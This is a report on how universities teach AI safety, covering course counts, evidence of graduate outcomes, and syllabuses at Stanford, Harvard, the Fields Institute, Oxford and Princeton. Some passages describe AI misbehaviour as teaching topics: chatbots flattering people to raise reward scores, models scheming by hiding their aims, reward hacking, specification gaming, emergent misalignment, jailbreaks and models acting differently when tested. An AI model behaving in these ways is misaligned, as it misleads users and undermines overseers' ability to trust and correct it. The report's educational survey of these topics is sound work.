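# How universities teach AI safety and what graduates can do with it

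## What is AI safety teaching, and what work is it meant to lead to?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse, or the pursuit of goals that nobody intended. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formation of AI safety and the neighbouring field of AI ethics to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. AI safety teaching now ranges from weekly student-run discussion groups to graduate seminars with research projects. The jobs it might lead to are broadly in research on AI models, audits of those models and the companies behind them, and policy.

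### AI safety and its neighbours

People in the field disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue for the broadest definition, under which any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI counts. This includes work on bias, misinformation and loss of privacy as much as work on AI-assisted terrorism. They also show that many researchers who would accept this definition use a narrower one in practice, reserving the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which used language models to sort research papers, deliberately adopted a narrow definition and classified most work on social bias as ethics. The paper therefore describes its finding that research on race falls under ethics as "partly true by construction". *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm and assigns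 deliberate attacks to security. The number of AI safety courses depends on which definition is used.

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings in training is a minor failure of alignment. But a model can do what its user wants and still be unsafe, for example by helping a criminal write malicious software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that the relevant intentions may be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so a claim that a model is aligned is unclear unless it specifies whose intentions are meant.

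AI governance covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that steer how people build and use AI. *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), for example, includes a company's ethics committee and its routines for managing risk alongside formal regulation. The term can cover both studying these arrangements and running them, as it does in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

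AI ethics asks who is harmed by AI systems, especially those already in use, and who is responsible for those harms. Its main themes are fairness, accountability and transparency. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) write that safety and ethics researchers diagnose failures differently. A safety researcher often traces a failure to a badly specified objective, while an ethics researcher traces it to social systems that encode old inequities and spread them at scale. The two fields still overlap a good deal. Both worry that models are hard to explain, though an ethics researcher may want an explanation that someone refused a welfare benefit can act on, while a safety researcher may want to see the computation inside the model. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found that both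 fields are also concerned with flawed benchmarks, misuse and weak governance.

Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mix much less than their subjects do. Across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field, although by a keyword count 51% of authors with two or more papers had published in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put 95.4% of their 3,555 papers in a category they call disengagement. That figure depends on a language model's scoring and a strict standard; a quarter of the ethics papers and two-fifths of the safety papers did at least mention the other field. Both studies cover research rather than syllabuses, but researchers write many of the syllabuses, and a course called "AI safety" may or may not include a week on fairness.

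### Three kinds of work

A researcher designs and runs experiments on models. For example, a researcher might ask whether a model behaves differently when it has reason to think that someone is testing it. The researcher writes two sets of prompts meant to differ only in that respect, runs the model on both many times, and scores the answers. The researcher then looks for more mundane explanations of any gap, such as one set of prompts being longer. A designed test of what a model can do or tends to do is called an evaluation, and building evaluations is a common research task. *What is it like doing AI safety work* describes one academic's typical day: papers first thing in the morning, a meeting with collaborators, email, the weekly lab meeting, a few hours of coding, then administration.

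A timetable like that doesn't show how researchers decide what to try next. *How I think about my research process*, by a supervisor of more than twenty papers, describes a project in stages, in which the researcher explores without a firm hypothesis, tests the ideas that emerge, and then turns the result into something other people can use. Knowing when to continue and when to change direction is part of what researchers call research taste, the ability to pick promising questions, scope them well and drop weak ones without being told. Some jobs require more of it than others. According to 80,000 Hours' career guide *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer can apply for contributor roles on empirical projects even without a background in machine learning. The guide describes a PhD at a top machine-learning department as the route to leading research, and very strong mathematics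 or theoretical computer science as the route to theoretical work.

An auditor gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and writes a finding. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish between verification and evaluation within an audit. Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation, in their broader use of the word, means measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. They want auditors to have access to training processes, governance records and the internal workings of models, and to interview staff, so auditors would spend much of their time reading documents and talking to people.

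The form of an audit finding predates AI. *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), published by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, sets the rules for auditors of US government programmes. It distinguishes between what auditors observe directly, what they read in existing records and what people tell them. A fully developed finding has four parts: criterion, condition, cause and effect. Suppose a company's policy requires a test for dangerous capabilities before every release (the criterion), but its records show that two of the last five models were released untested (the condition). The cause is that nobody had authority to delay a release for a late test, and the effect is that users received two models whose dangers the company had not measured. A manager's assurance that the tests took place would be weak evidence on its own, since GAO generally rates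 evidence from a knowledgeable and unbiased third party above evidence from the management under audit.

The criteria for evaluating AI systems are often unsettled. Accountants have begun to offer assurance on these systems, and the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier: CPAs as AI system evaluators* reports that criteria are hard to choose because there is no comprehensive framework.

Policy workers draft memos, rules and advice for readers such as ministers, regulators and the boards of AI companies, who often need a recommendation by a fixed date. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), an analysis of international governance documents, illustrates the range of subjects: testing and risk management inside organisations, certification and incident reporting in particular sectors, and legal rights for society at large. A memo on incident reporting, for example, would set out which events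 a company must report, to whom and how fast, what the duty would cost, and what other industries do. Policy workers also face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. A rule made before the science is firm may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting may allow serious harm.

### Forms of teaching

A credit course counts towards a university degree, and students normally receive a mark for it. In a student-led course, students plan and run the sessions, sometimes for credit. A degree combines many courses over a year or more, often with a thesis. AI safety may be the whole subject of the degree or one option within a degree in computer science, law or public policy.

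Campus reading groups require less of participants. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), run by a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lasts eight weeks and meets in small sections with experienced facilitators, with no work between meetings. MAIA calls its participants "fellows", but in the stricter sense a fellowship is a selective, usually paid programme of weeks or months in which a participant does a project under a mentor. The title on a CV could refer to either, so it needs checking.

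A professional certificate shows that someone, usually already employed, has met a professional body's standard. ISACA, an association of information-technology auditors, launched a certificate in AI audit in May 2025, according to the careers site Tech Jack Solutions, which lists an existing audit certificate as a prerequisite. Such a certificate adds AI to a trade the holder already practises, whereas a reading group may be a student's first contact with the subject.

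Even a course taken for credit may aim for much less than job readiness. Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026), who designed a seven-week graduate course in Japan, define AI safety education in *Beyond Prompting* as awareness and baseline competence in recognising common failures, planning simple evaluations and proposing practical remedies. A student who reached that standard could probably follow an audit report but would need much more practice to write one.

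### A ladder of evidence

Providers of all these forms of teaching can point to some sign of success, but some signs are much stronger than others. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, using invented claims about an imaginary course as examples.

| Evidence | A typical claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | 80 students took the course | Whether they learned anything |
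| Satisfaction | 90% would recommend it | Whether they can do anything new |
| Demonstrated skill | 60 students reproduced a published result | Whether they could do such work in a job, with nobody setting the task |
| Job placement | 20 graduates work in AI safety a year later | Whether they would have got there anyway |
| Counterfactual effect | 5 more graduates work in AI safety than would have done without the course | Whether other students would benefit as much |

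Part of this ladder is familiar from workplace training. *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009) recounts how Don Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959 to judge training courses by reaction, learning, behaviour and results. Satisfaction is a reaction, and demonstrated skill is a form of learning. Behaviour means what people do differently once back at work, which is hard for a university to see, and a job title is a poor substitute for it. The top rung matches GAO's standard for audits that estimate a programme's impact, which counts as effect only the change that auditors can attribute to the programme.

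Job placement falls short of that standard because of selection effects, which are differences in outcome that come from who was admitted rather than what they were taught. Imagine a fellowship that takes 20 of 200 applicants and favours people who have already published research. A year later, 16 of the 20 fellows (80%) work in AI safety, compared with 36 of the 180 rejected applicants (20%). If 14 of the fellows would have found such jobs anyway, the fellowship added two people, which raised the placement rate by 10 percentage points. Comparing fellows with rejected applicants would put the increase at 60 points.

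Nobody can observe those 14 directly. The fellowship could estimate their number by choosing 40 finalists of similar strength and admitting 20 of them at random, because only chance would then decide who got a place. A university elective has the same problem even if it admits everyone who applies, because some of the students who sign up for a seminar on AI safety will already have decided on the career.

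### When graduates do not answer

Placement figures often come from surveys that some graduates never answer. Graduates without a job in the field may be less likely to reply because they have less to report, so the figures could overstate how many found one. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data*, a guide for social scientists, describes a similar bias in which a survey overstates median income because people on low incomes are less likely to answer the income question.

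Counting non-respondents first as failures and then as successes shows how much they could change a survey's result. Suppose a course has 100 graduates, 60 of them answer, and 45 of those work in AI safety. The headline figure would be 75%. If none of the 40 non-respondents work in AI safety, the true share is 45%, and if all of them do, it is 85%. The true share lies within this range, provided the 60 answered truthfully. In general, if *r* is the share who respond and *p* is the success rate among them, the lower bound is *rp* and the upper bound is *rp* + (1 − *r*). The gap between the bounds equals the share who did not reply, so a bigger survey with the same response rate does not narrow it.

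Bounds can also show that a ranking is unreliable. Suppose a second course has 100 graduates too, of whom 90 reply, and 54 of those work in the field. Its headline figure is 60%, well below the first course's 75%, but its bounds are 54% and 64%. The first course's true figure could be anywhere from 45% to 85%, so we can't tell from the surveys which course did better.

Horowitz and Manski (1995), in *Censoring of Outcomes and Regressors Due to Survey Nonresponse*, formalized the method and applied it to a long-running survey of young Americans. Of those who answered in 1991, 78.0% had a job. Because 18.4% of the original sample was missing, the employment rate for the whole sample could be anywhere between 63.6% and 82.1%. The survey's official weights, which are meant to correct for missing people, gave 79.6%, which is right only if 86.7% of the non-respondents had jobs. Excluding people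 who were not interviewed at the very start narrowed the bounds to 70.9% and 80.0%, but those bounds described a smaller group. A course that surveys only the students who finished likewise excludes its dropouts from the result.

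## How much AI safety do universities teach, and to whom?

Nobody has published a full count of AI safety courses. Individual course pages give a rough history, and a 2026 survey of American AI degrees comes closest to measuring how much is taught. Most of the credit courses described below are for graduate students or advanced undergraduates in computing. Student-run reading groups admit a wider range of people but offer much less teaching.

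### The first credit courses

Universities first taught AI safety as one topic among several. In autumn 2016, *The Artificial Intelligence Seminar* at the University of Washington covered safety alongside explainable AI and ethics, and participants read *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a research agenda published that year.

By spring 2018 at least two American universities gave credit for courses with AI safety in the title. Stanford University's *CS 521* (2018) consisted of eight guest talks, and students earned credit by attending six. The speakers included an engineering director from Lyft's self-driving car project and Paul Christiano of OpenAI, who discussed how to train AI on goals that are hard to measure. Columbia University's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018) required papers and a final project, and was open only to students who had taken an advanced course in AI or a related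 subject. They began with Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the risks of machines far more capable than people, and went on to privacy, unemployment and autonomous weapons.

Courses devoted entirely to alignment came later. The University of Utah's *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment* (2022) was worth three credit hours. In *Call for suggestions* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak asked online for advice on planning Harvard's first AI safety course. Elad Hazan replied with materials from a Princeton course held about two years earlier. By then Princeton had run a newer version of its seminar, *COS 598A*, under Peter Henderson. Other readers mentioned courses at Toronto and Stanford, and one had been teaching AI safety in a philosophy department for a couple of years.

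The 2026 courses include UC Santa Barbara's *AI Alignment*, UMass Amherst's *CS 690S* and, in Germany, the University of Tübingen's *AI Safety*, a lecture course with exercises for master's students. The Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, has a shared graduate course on the mathematics of AI safety (*Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course*). The University of Hong Kong includes readings on catastrophic risk and AI governance in a general-education course, so the subject reaches students who may never study computing.

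The subject has clearly spread since 2018, but its growth rate can't be estimated from these examples because old course pages disappear and searches find well-known universities more easily than obscure ones.

### AI degrees in the United States

The best count of American AI teaching, *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026), covers degree programmes. It used software to find the websites of computing departments and a language model to filter the results. About a third of the links the software first found were wrong, so people checked and replaced them. A second program then labelled each degree by type, and people verified every label before the map was published.

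The search covered 569 four-year institutions, which produced 86% of US computer science graduates in 2023. As of April 2026, it had found 73 AI majors, 89 minors, 118 concentrations (specialised tracks inside another degree) and 90 other tracks, such as certificates. It found at least one AI programme at 249 of the institutions (44%). The number of majors was up from 62 at the end of January. Some of that increase may be programmes the software missed the first time, although Muzny and colleagues report that many were new.

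They then read the requirements of the 66 majors and 87 minors that had published them in full. A course in responsible or ethical AI was compulsory in 25 of the majors (37.9%) and 21 of the minors (24.1%). By comparison, 77% of the majors required a course in machine learning.

The classification has no category for safety. A compulsory safety course could have been counted under responsible AI or "miscellaneous AI", and a compulsory ethics course might cover fairness and privacy without mentioning alignment. The 37.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many AI majors must study safety, and the true figure could be higher or lower. The map also excludes graduate degrees and anything taught outside computing departments. Muzny and colleagues leave detecting individual AI courses to future research.

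### Electives, units and whole degrees

Most of the courses named so far are standalone electives. These are the easiest for a university to arrange, since one interested professor can be enough, but they mainly reach students who already want to learn about AI safety.

A unit inside a broader degree reaches everyone who enrols, though it gets less time. The University of Chicago announced its first degree devoted entirely to AI in *UChicago launches new master's degree in applied AI* (2026). Over nine months, students will take five electives and four core courses, one of which covers "AI security, safety and governance". Safety will share about a ninth of the degree with security and governance, unless students choose electives that also cover it. The programme is for people who already have a strong technical background.

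Several British universities have created whole degrees in AI governance or ethics. Varsity's *University launches UK's first Master's degree in responsible use of artificial intelligence* reported an early one at Cambridge, a two-year, part-time course with a first cohort in October 2021. Leeds scheduled an MSc in AI ethics and society for September 2026, according to its *Creating future AI leaders*. A new master's at Imperial College London combines technical AI training with economics, law and governance. Lee and Singleton, in *Imperial launches UK's first master's degree*, describe it as the first in the country to do so.

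Oxford followed in October 2026 by announcing a twelve-month MSc in Law, Governance and AI, open to graduates and professionals from a range of backgrounds. *New Oxford MSc tackles the challenges of governing AI* (2026) stresses accountability, public benefit and legal responsibility. The university expects the first students in 2027–28 (*Faculty of Law and DPIR launch new MSc*).

The British programmes dedicated to technical AI safety are doctoral. York opened applications for a centre for doctoral training in December 2023. Its announcement, *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* (2023), described the centre as the UK's only multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on AI safety. The *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* takes four years full-time and combines computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics. It focuses on the safety of autonomous systems, so it overlaps only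 partly with a seminar on aligning language models. King's College London and Imperial run another centre, whose *PhD programme* concentrates on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and models that make it possible to verify what a system will do.

A taught master's in technical safety seems harder to find. The organisers of one *AI evaluation programme* present it as a foundation for "the first MSc in the field", so they evidently believed none existed yet.

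Most of these degrees are too new to have a track record. Chicago and Oxford have not yet admitted students to theirs, and York's first doctoral students started in 2024/25, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts*. On a four-year timetable, they will finish around 2028. Cambridge's part-time master's could have produced graduates from 2023, but it teaches responsible AI, a broader subject than AI safety.

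### Reading groups on campus

Student groups teach AI safety outside the curriculum. In spring 2026, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) ran an eight-week course that began with forecasts of AI progress, moved on to how training can give a model the wrong goals, and ended with law, governance and careers. The course takes two hours a week and requires no background in AI. Anyone may apply, but MIT students get preference.

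That is 16 hours in total. The Tübingen course is worth six credit points, or 150 to 180 hours of study at the usual European rate. A reading group can introduce the main arguments in 16 hours, but that leaves little time for experiments or writing.

MAIA began in 2022 and now has more than 300 active members. *About MAIA* describes the group as a club for people worried about human extinction from AI. That concern is much narrower than the definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour. Many members therefore arrive already motivated to work on the problem. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation formerly called Open Philanthropy, funds the group.

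*Update on Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment* describes how one group of about 15 students grew into two large organisations in three months. More than 230 people applied for their introductory programme, and about 130 enrolled in its 13 weekly reading groups. Fewer than half, about 60, were still attending at the time of the update, so the enrolment figure overstates how many people got the full course.

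Only 37 of the top 100 American universities have an AI safety student group, according to *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (2026), a post by the AI Safety Seeding Initiative. The initiative recruits students to start new groups, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap, but it also published a list of universities without a group, including Duke, New York University and Johns Hopkins. A founder has to speak in public and spend a lot of time organising, usually alone at first. In the initiative's experience, the students best suited to the job are often busy with something else.

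The same post cites a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which a university group was the most common influence on their careers. The survey left out group members who went into other work, so it can't show how often groups lead to a career in the field.

### What limits the supply

The main shortage appears to be of teachers. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments and laboratories, sent a survey about AI teaching in 2023–24 to 149 academic units with large undergraduate computing programmes. *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results. Of the units that replied, 95% named a lack of available faculty as the top obstacle to offering more AI courses, 61% wanted more courses or sections, and only 34% offered more than two distinct undergraduate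 AI courses.

However, only 56 of the 149 units replied. By the bounds from the previous section, between 36% and 98% of all 149 would name faculty as the top obstacle. Departments short of staff may have been more willing to reply. The survey also covered AI, machine learning and robotics in general. The pool of possible teachers is presumably even smaller for a safety course, which needs someone who knows both modern AI and the safety literature.

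Researchers disagree about why teachers are scarce. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found little evidence that technology companies had distorted the academic job market by luring professors away, a common explanation for the shortage. The number of new PhDs entering academia each year had stayed roughly constant while student demand grew, and universities had not created enough posts to keep up. CSET also said it could not be certain that a teaching gap existed.

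Newer evidence suggests that industry plays a larger role. Cowit and colleagues also convened 202 people involved in AI education for 32 roundtable discussions, where participants described intense competition for staff and said new hires soon left for better-paid jobs. These are impressions from people chosen for their commitment to AI teaching, whereas CSET used labour-market data. But CSET's data predate the boom that followed ChatGPT. Funding more posts would help quickly if universities have too few, but some would stay empty if candidates prefer industry.

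Existing faculty have little reason to fill the gap. Roundtable participants complained that universities judge faculty on grants and publications and give little credit for designing courses. AI courses also need rewriting every year, and faculty often do this unpaid on weekends and during summers.

New degrees also face slow approval. Muzny and colleagues estimate that a new AI degree spends one to two years in university governance, and suggest that concentrations are more common because they fit inside existing degrees. A single course can start much faster. In the months before his course began, Barak was still unsure what to include and asked for suggestions.

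AI safety courses may have few places. Barak capped enrolment in his Harvard course to keep discussion workable and because computing power was limited (*AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, 2025). Applicants from Harvard and MIT had to complete an assignment to be considered. Limited computing power is a problem for other courses too, because students learn to test models by running them. One instructor at the roundtables had seen a single project use up a whole class's computing allowance in a weekend.

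Students outside computing have the most trouble getting into AI classes. Participants in the roundtables said the classes were so full that even computer science majors were not guaranteed a place, and thought it was difficult or almost impossible for many other students to get in. A law or politics student who wants to work on AI policy may therefore be unable to take the technical course and have to rely on a governance degree or a reading group.

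### What a full count would need

How much AI safety universities teach depends on the definition of AI safety. Stanford University's list of courses on safe and trustworthy AI includes one on governing AI, but also courses on robot autonomy, feedback control and navigation, which a definition limited to alignment or catastrophic risk would exclude.

The search would have to cover philosophy, law and public policy departments, as well as units inside broader courses. It couldn't rely on titles, because some courses cover safety under a general name. Washington's 2016 seminar did so for one term, and a search of the course catalogue would have missed it. The count should also separate credit courses from other programmes, because directories often mix them. AI Safety Atlas' *AI Safety Courses*, a list of programmes that use a shared textbook, includes both courses at the École normale supérieure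 in Paris and the University of British Columbia and programmes run outside universities. The count should also record whether each course ran that year and how many students took it.

A study of a related subject shows how such a search might work. No database indexes university programmes in health AI either, so *Data Provenance and Ethics in the Curricula of U.S. Health AI Education* (2026) combined Google searches, lists from two AI assistants and references in earlier reviews. It published all the queries so that others could repeat the search.

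Using several sources also makes it possible to estimate how many courses they all missed. Suppose one search finds 60 safety courses and a second finds 50, with 30 appearing in both. The second search found half of the first one's courses, so if the searches are independent, it probably found about half of all safety courses. That puts the total at about 100, of which both searches missed about 20. In practice, both searches would be more likely to find courses at famous universities, so the true total would be higher.

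Sampling universities at random would take less work than surveying them all. Muzny and colleagues cite a 2024 master's thesis that reports a hand count of AI courses at 80 research universities in the United States and Canada. The most common number per university was three. If a similar count found safety courses at 20 of 80 randomly chosen universities, the estimate for all such universities would be 25%, give or take about ten percentage points.

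## What do the courses cover?

Most AI safety courses teach how modern AI models work, how they fail and how to test for those failures. Governance courses vary more. Some teach existing law on copyright, discrimination and liability, while others start from possible future catastrophes. AI ethics courses overlap with safety and governance courses but spend little time on future systems.

### A common sequence

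Phan and colleagues compared nine courses and programmes, six outside Japan and three inside it, to show where their own Japanese course fits. In the university courses outside Japan, students first learn the basics of machine learning and generative models, then safety concepts, and then do evaluation work, in which they design tests, analyse failures and propose remedies. The safety concepts include alignment, robustness (how well a model copes with unusual or hostile inputs) and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). The comparison covers some well-known courses, and Phan and colleagues call it "illustrative rather than exhaustive", so it can't show how common this sequence is.

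Their own seven-week course follows the same order. The first two weeks cover machine learning and older generative models. The third introduces the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and gives an overview of alignment. Later weeks cover the theory of AI agents, interpretability, evaluation and governance. Students plan tests but don't write code.

Phan and colleagues also rated each course for technical practice, such as attacking a model or reproducing a published result. Three of the six entries outside Japan offered substantial practice, one offered some and two offered little. All three Japanese entries offered little, although the amount varied at one. For example, *AI and Social Justice* at the University of Tokyo covers hiring, policing, health care and welfare through lectures, case discussions and design workshops.

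This comparison is limited because the Japanese entries are about ethics, human-centred AI and governance, whereas most of the foreign ones are specialist safety courses. An ethics course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also got the lowest rating. The scan is therefore evidence that Japan has few courses like Stanford's, but not that Japanese universities teach the same subject less technically. The ratings are also rough. Phan and colleagues write in one place that a Princeton seminar includes coding projects that reproduce safety papers, and in another that it consists of readings and talks with little technical practice.

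### Technical courses

Technical courses differ in how much machine learning they teach before covering safety. Harvard and Oxford expect students to already know how to train a basic neural network. Stanford offers newcomers an optional recap lecture. The Fields Institute course has no formal prerequisites and covers how models learn in its second and third weeks.

Stanford's CS120 is an undergraduate introduction to AI safety. For autumn 2025, Stanford (2025) scheduled lectures on human preferences, training data, red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), interpretability, evaluation and the supervision of advanced AI. Guests from OpenAI discussed AI and mental health, and Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spoke about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. Students read technical papers each week, answer quizzes and finish with a project, which can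 be an experiment, a literature review or policy recommendations.

Two early lectures deal with human preferences. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. The scores reflect what people chose, which may differ from what was true or good for them, so a chatbot can raise its score through flattery. People also disagree about which answers are better. A guest lecture on social-choice theory, the study of how groups combine conflicting preferences,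 addressed this problem.

Stanford (2024) scheduled two lectures on interpretability and one on the trouble with treating AI as if it were human. The 2025 edition of the course had one lecture on interpretability and added mental health, systems of several interacting models, and formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check what a system will do. Both editions covered human preferences, data, attacks and the supervision of advanced AI.

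Harvard's seminar covers more societal topics. The course page, *CS 2881R* (Barak, 2025), lists 13 weekly sessions of nearly three hours each. After early sessions on training and attacks, students moved on to the rules companies write for their models, content moderation, economic effects, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military and surveillance uses. One session covered recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Another covered scheming, in which a model hides its aims while appearing to cooperate. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (2025), Barak called the course a "tasting menu" and said many of the topics deserved their own courses.

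The seminar opened with emergent misalignment, which students had reproduced before the first class, according to their notes in *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 1 Introduction* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when a well-behaved model is trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, and starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. A developer who tested only the model's medical answers would miss most of the damage. For the first class, Barak planned an experiment to train a model on the answers of another model with a "good persona" and test whether the good behaviour also spread to other tasks.

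Harvard ran the course again in autumn 2026, and the lecture notes in Windows on Theory's *ML Theory seminar* (2026) show a shift in emphasis. Carlini, who had lectured in 2025 on how people attack models, lectured on cyber capabilities in 2026. Recursive self-improvement came two weeks earlier in the course, and John Schulman lectured on grading and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored.

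The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) is the most mathematical of the four courses. It lists ten weeks of topics followed by two weeks of student presentations. The topics include forecasts of AI capabilities, the theory of deep learning, jailbreaks, game theory for interacting AI agents, formal guarantees and mathematical models of goal-directed behaviour. Students are supposed to end the course with a viable research project that adds something new to the field.

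In the fifth week, students study the geometry of a model's internal states. As a language model processes text, it turns each word or part of a word into a long list of *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point **h** in *d*-dimensional space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as "this text is in French" corresponds to a direction **w** in that space. A researcher can test for the concept with a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of **h** by the matching entry of **w**, adds up the results and checks whether the total, **w**·**h**, exceeds some threshold.

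A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *d*. A model with 4,000 dimensions can therefore store many more than 4,000 concepts, though the concepts interfere with one another somewhat. Researchers call this superposition, and it is one reason why models are hard to interpret. The sixth week of the Fields Institute course covers applications such as monitoring models for signs of unsafe behaviour and steering them by changing their internal states.

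Oxford's course lasts only five days. *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025) scheduled three-hour lectures from Monday to Thursday and guest speakers on Friday. The lectures introduced the alignment problem on Monday, then covered training methods and evaluation on Tuesday, interpretability and monitoring on Wednesday, and governance, economics and security on Thursday. Any Oxford student could attend them. Students from one doctoral centre also spent each afternoon in a lab and wrote a 1,500-word report on a way alignment can fail.

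Monday's lab used grid worlds, simple boards on which a simulated agent moves one square at a time. Suppose the agent earns a point for reaching a coin, and the coin always lies in the top right corner during training. If someone then moves the coin, the agent may still head for the corner. The reward was correct, but the agent learned a different goal that worked equally well in training. This is goal misgeneralisation, and training with the coin in many places would help prevent it. In specification gaming, the reward itself is wrong. An agent that earns a point every time it touches a coin may step on and off the same coin forever, and more varied training would not stop it.

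In a lab on activation patching, a student runs a model on "The capital of Italy is" and then on "The capital of France is", and copies part of the model's internal state from the France run into the Italy run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that part of the model carries information about the country. Patching tests whether the model uses this information, while a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state) can show only that it is present.

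The table compares how much time Stanford, Barak, the Fields Institute and Barez scheduled for seven topics. A lecturer may have mentioned a topic that is not on the schedule.

| Topic | Stanford CS120 (2025) | Harvard CS 2881R (2025) | Fields Institute (2026) | Oxford intensive (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human preferences | Two lectures | Part of a session | Part of a week | Part of a day |
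| Jailbreaks and other attacks | Two lectures | One session | One week | Not listed |
| Interpretability | One lecture | One session | Two weeks | Most of a day |
| Formal methods | Part of a lecture | Not listed | One week | Not listed |
| Supervising advanced AI | One lecture | Not listed | One week | Part of a day |
| Economic effects | Not listed | One session | Not listed | Part of a day |
| Government and regulation | Part of a lecture | Part of a session | Not listed | Part of a day |

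Only human preferences and interpretability appear in all four columns, so two graduates who both list "AI safety" on a CV may have studied quite different things. Auditing appears by name only in Harvard's schedule, as one item in a session that also covered emotional reliance and regulation.

### Governance and law

Stanford's governance course has no prerequisites and four instructors, drawn from law, political science and computer science. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 planned lectures, starting with competing forecasts of AI's future and the history of nuclear power, biotechnology and the internet. Students then learn how models work, followed by fairness, disinformation, privacy, European and American law, and the approaches of China, India and several other regions. Later lectures cover jobs, energy, national security, company rules,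 copyright and AI agents.

The lecture on American law shows how the course connects technical facts to policy. Several laws and proposals apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Such a threshold is attractive because developers can estimate the amount before training begins, and regulators can leave small companies alone. But better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, so a fixed threshold can miss dangerous models. It can also miss the computing a model uses after training to work through a hard problem. Persily and colleagues assign one paper on the functions of these thresholds and another on their limitations.

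The required reading is heavy, with 132 pages for the first class and 218 for the lecture on fairness. Students outside the law school write a philosophy paper of 3,000 to 3,500 words and, in groups of up to three, a policy memo for a specific audience. They also choose a risk, such as deception or persuasion, criticise the existing tests for it and design a better one, with metrics, a data plan and an account of how regulators could use it. They can earn extra credit by trying the test on a few models. Law students also work on the memo, but their grade depends on a research paper of at least 25 pages.

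Auditing gets more attention here than in the technical courses. The reading list includes a proposal for auditing language models at three levels, an argument that auditors need more than the ability to query a model from outside, and a proposal to protect independent testers from retaliation by AI companies. None of the three assignments requires students to carry out an audit.

Open Casebook's *A template syllabus* is a free 16-week course plan that law teachers can cut or rearrange. It assumes no earlier knowledge of AI. Students start with the potentially catastrophic consequences of AI developing without adequate laws and norms, then study particular risks, and then the legal tools that might reduce them.

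Most of the written work concerns a single risk that the student picks. Students review the literature, write a memo to a particular official with the power to act, and pitch their proposal in ten minutes. In shorter exercises, they work backwards from a threat to identify what makes it more or less likely, who could change that, what those people could do, and what the law allows. For example, a student worried about AI-assisted bioweapons might start from how easily people can order synthetic DNA. The companies that make it could screen orders, so the student would then have to find out whether any of the agencies that oversee them has the authority to require screening. Open Casebook's plan is a template, so it shows what its designers recommend, which may differ from what any class has studied.

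Princeton's course focuses most on existing law. Henderson (2024) organised most weeks of *Artificial Intelligence, Law, & Public Policy* around an area of American law and the cases that test it. Students read the New York Times's complaint against Microsoft over training data, a 1988 case about an advertiser that imitated a singer's voice, and a suit against a company that sells software for screening job applicants. Four weeks cover government agencies, including the agencies' own use of AI. Students respond to the readings every week and write a long paper in three stages: a proposal with a literature review, a first draft and a final version.

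In the week on liability, for example, students read *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a 1991 case in which two people became seriously ill after relying on a book to identify wild mushrooms. The court held that the publisher was not liable for the book's errors. A chatbot could give the same bad advice, and students decide whether the law should treat the chatbot like a book, a defective product or something else. They also consider Section 230, an American statute that protects online services from liability for what their users post. The protection may not cover a chatbot's answers, because they come from the company's own model.

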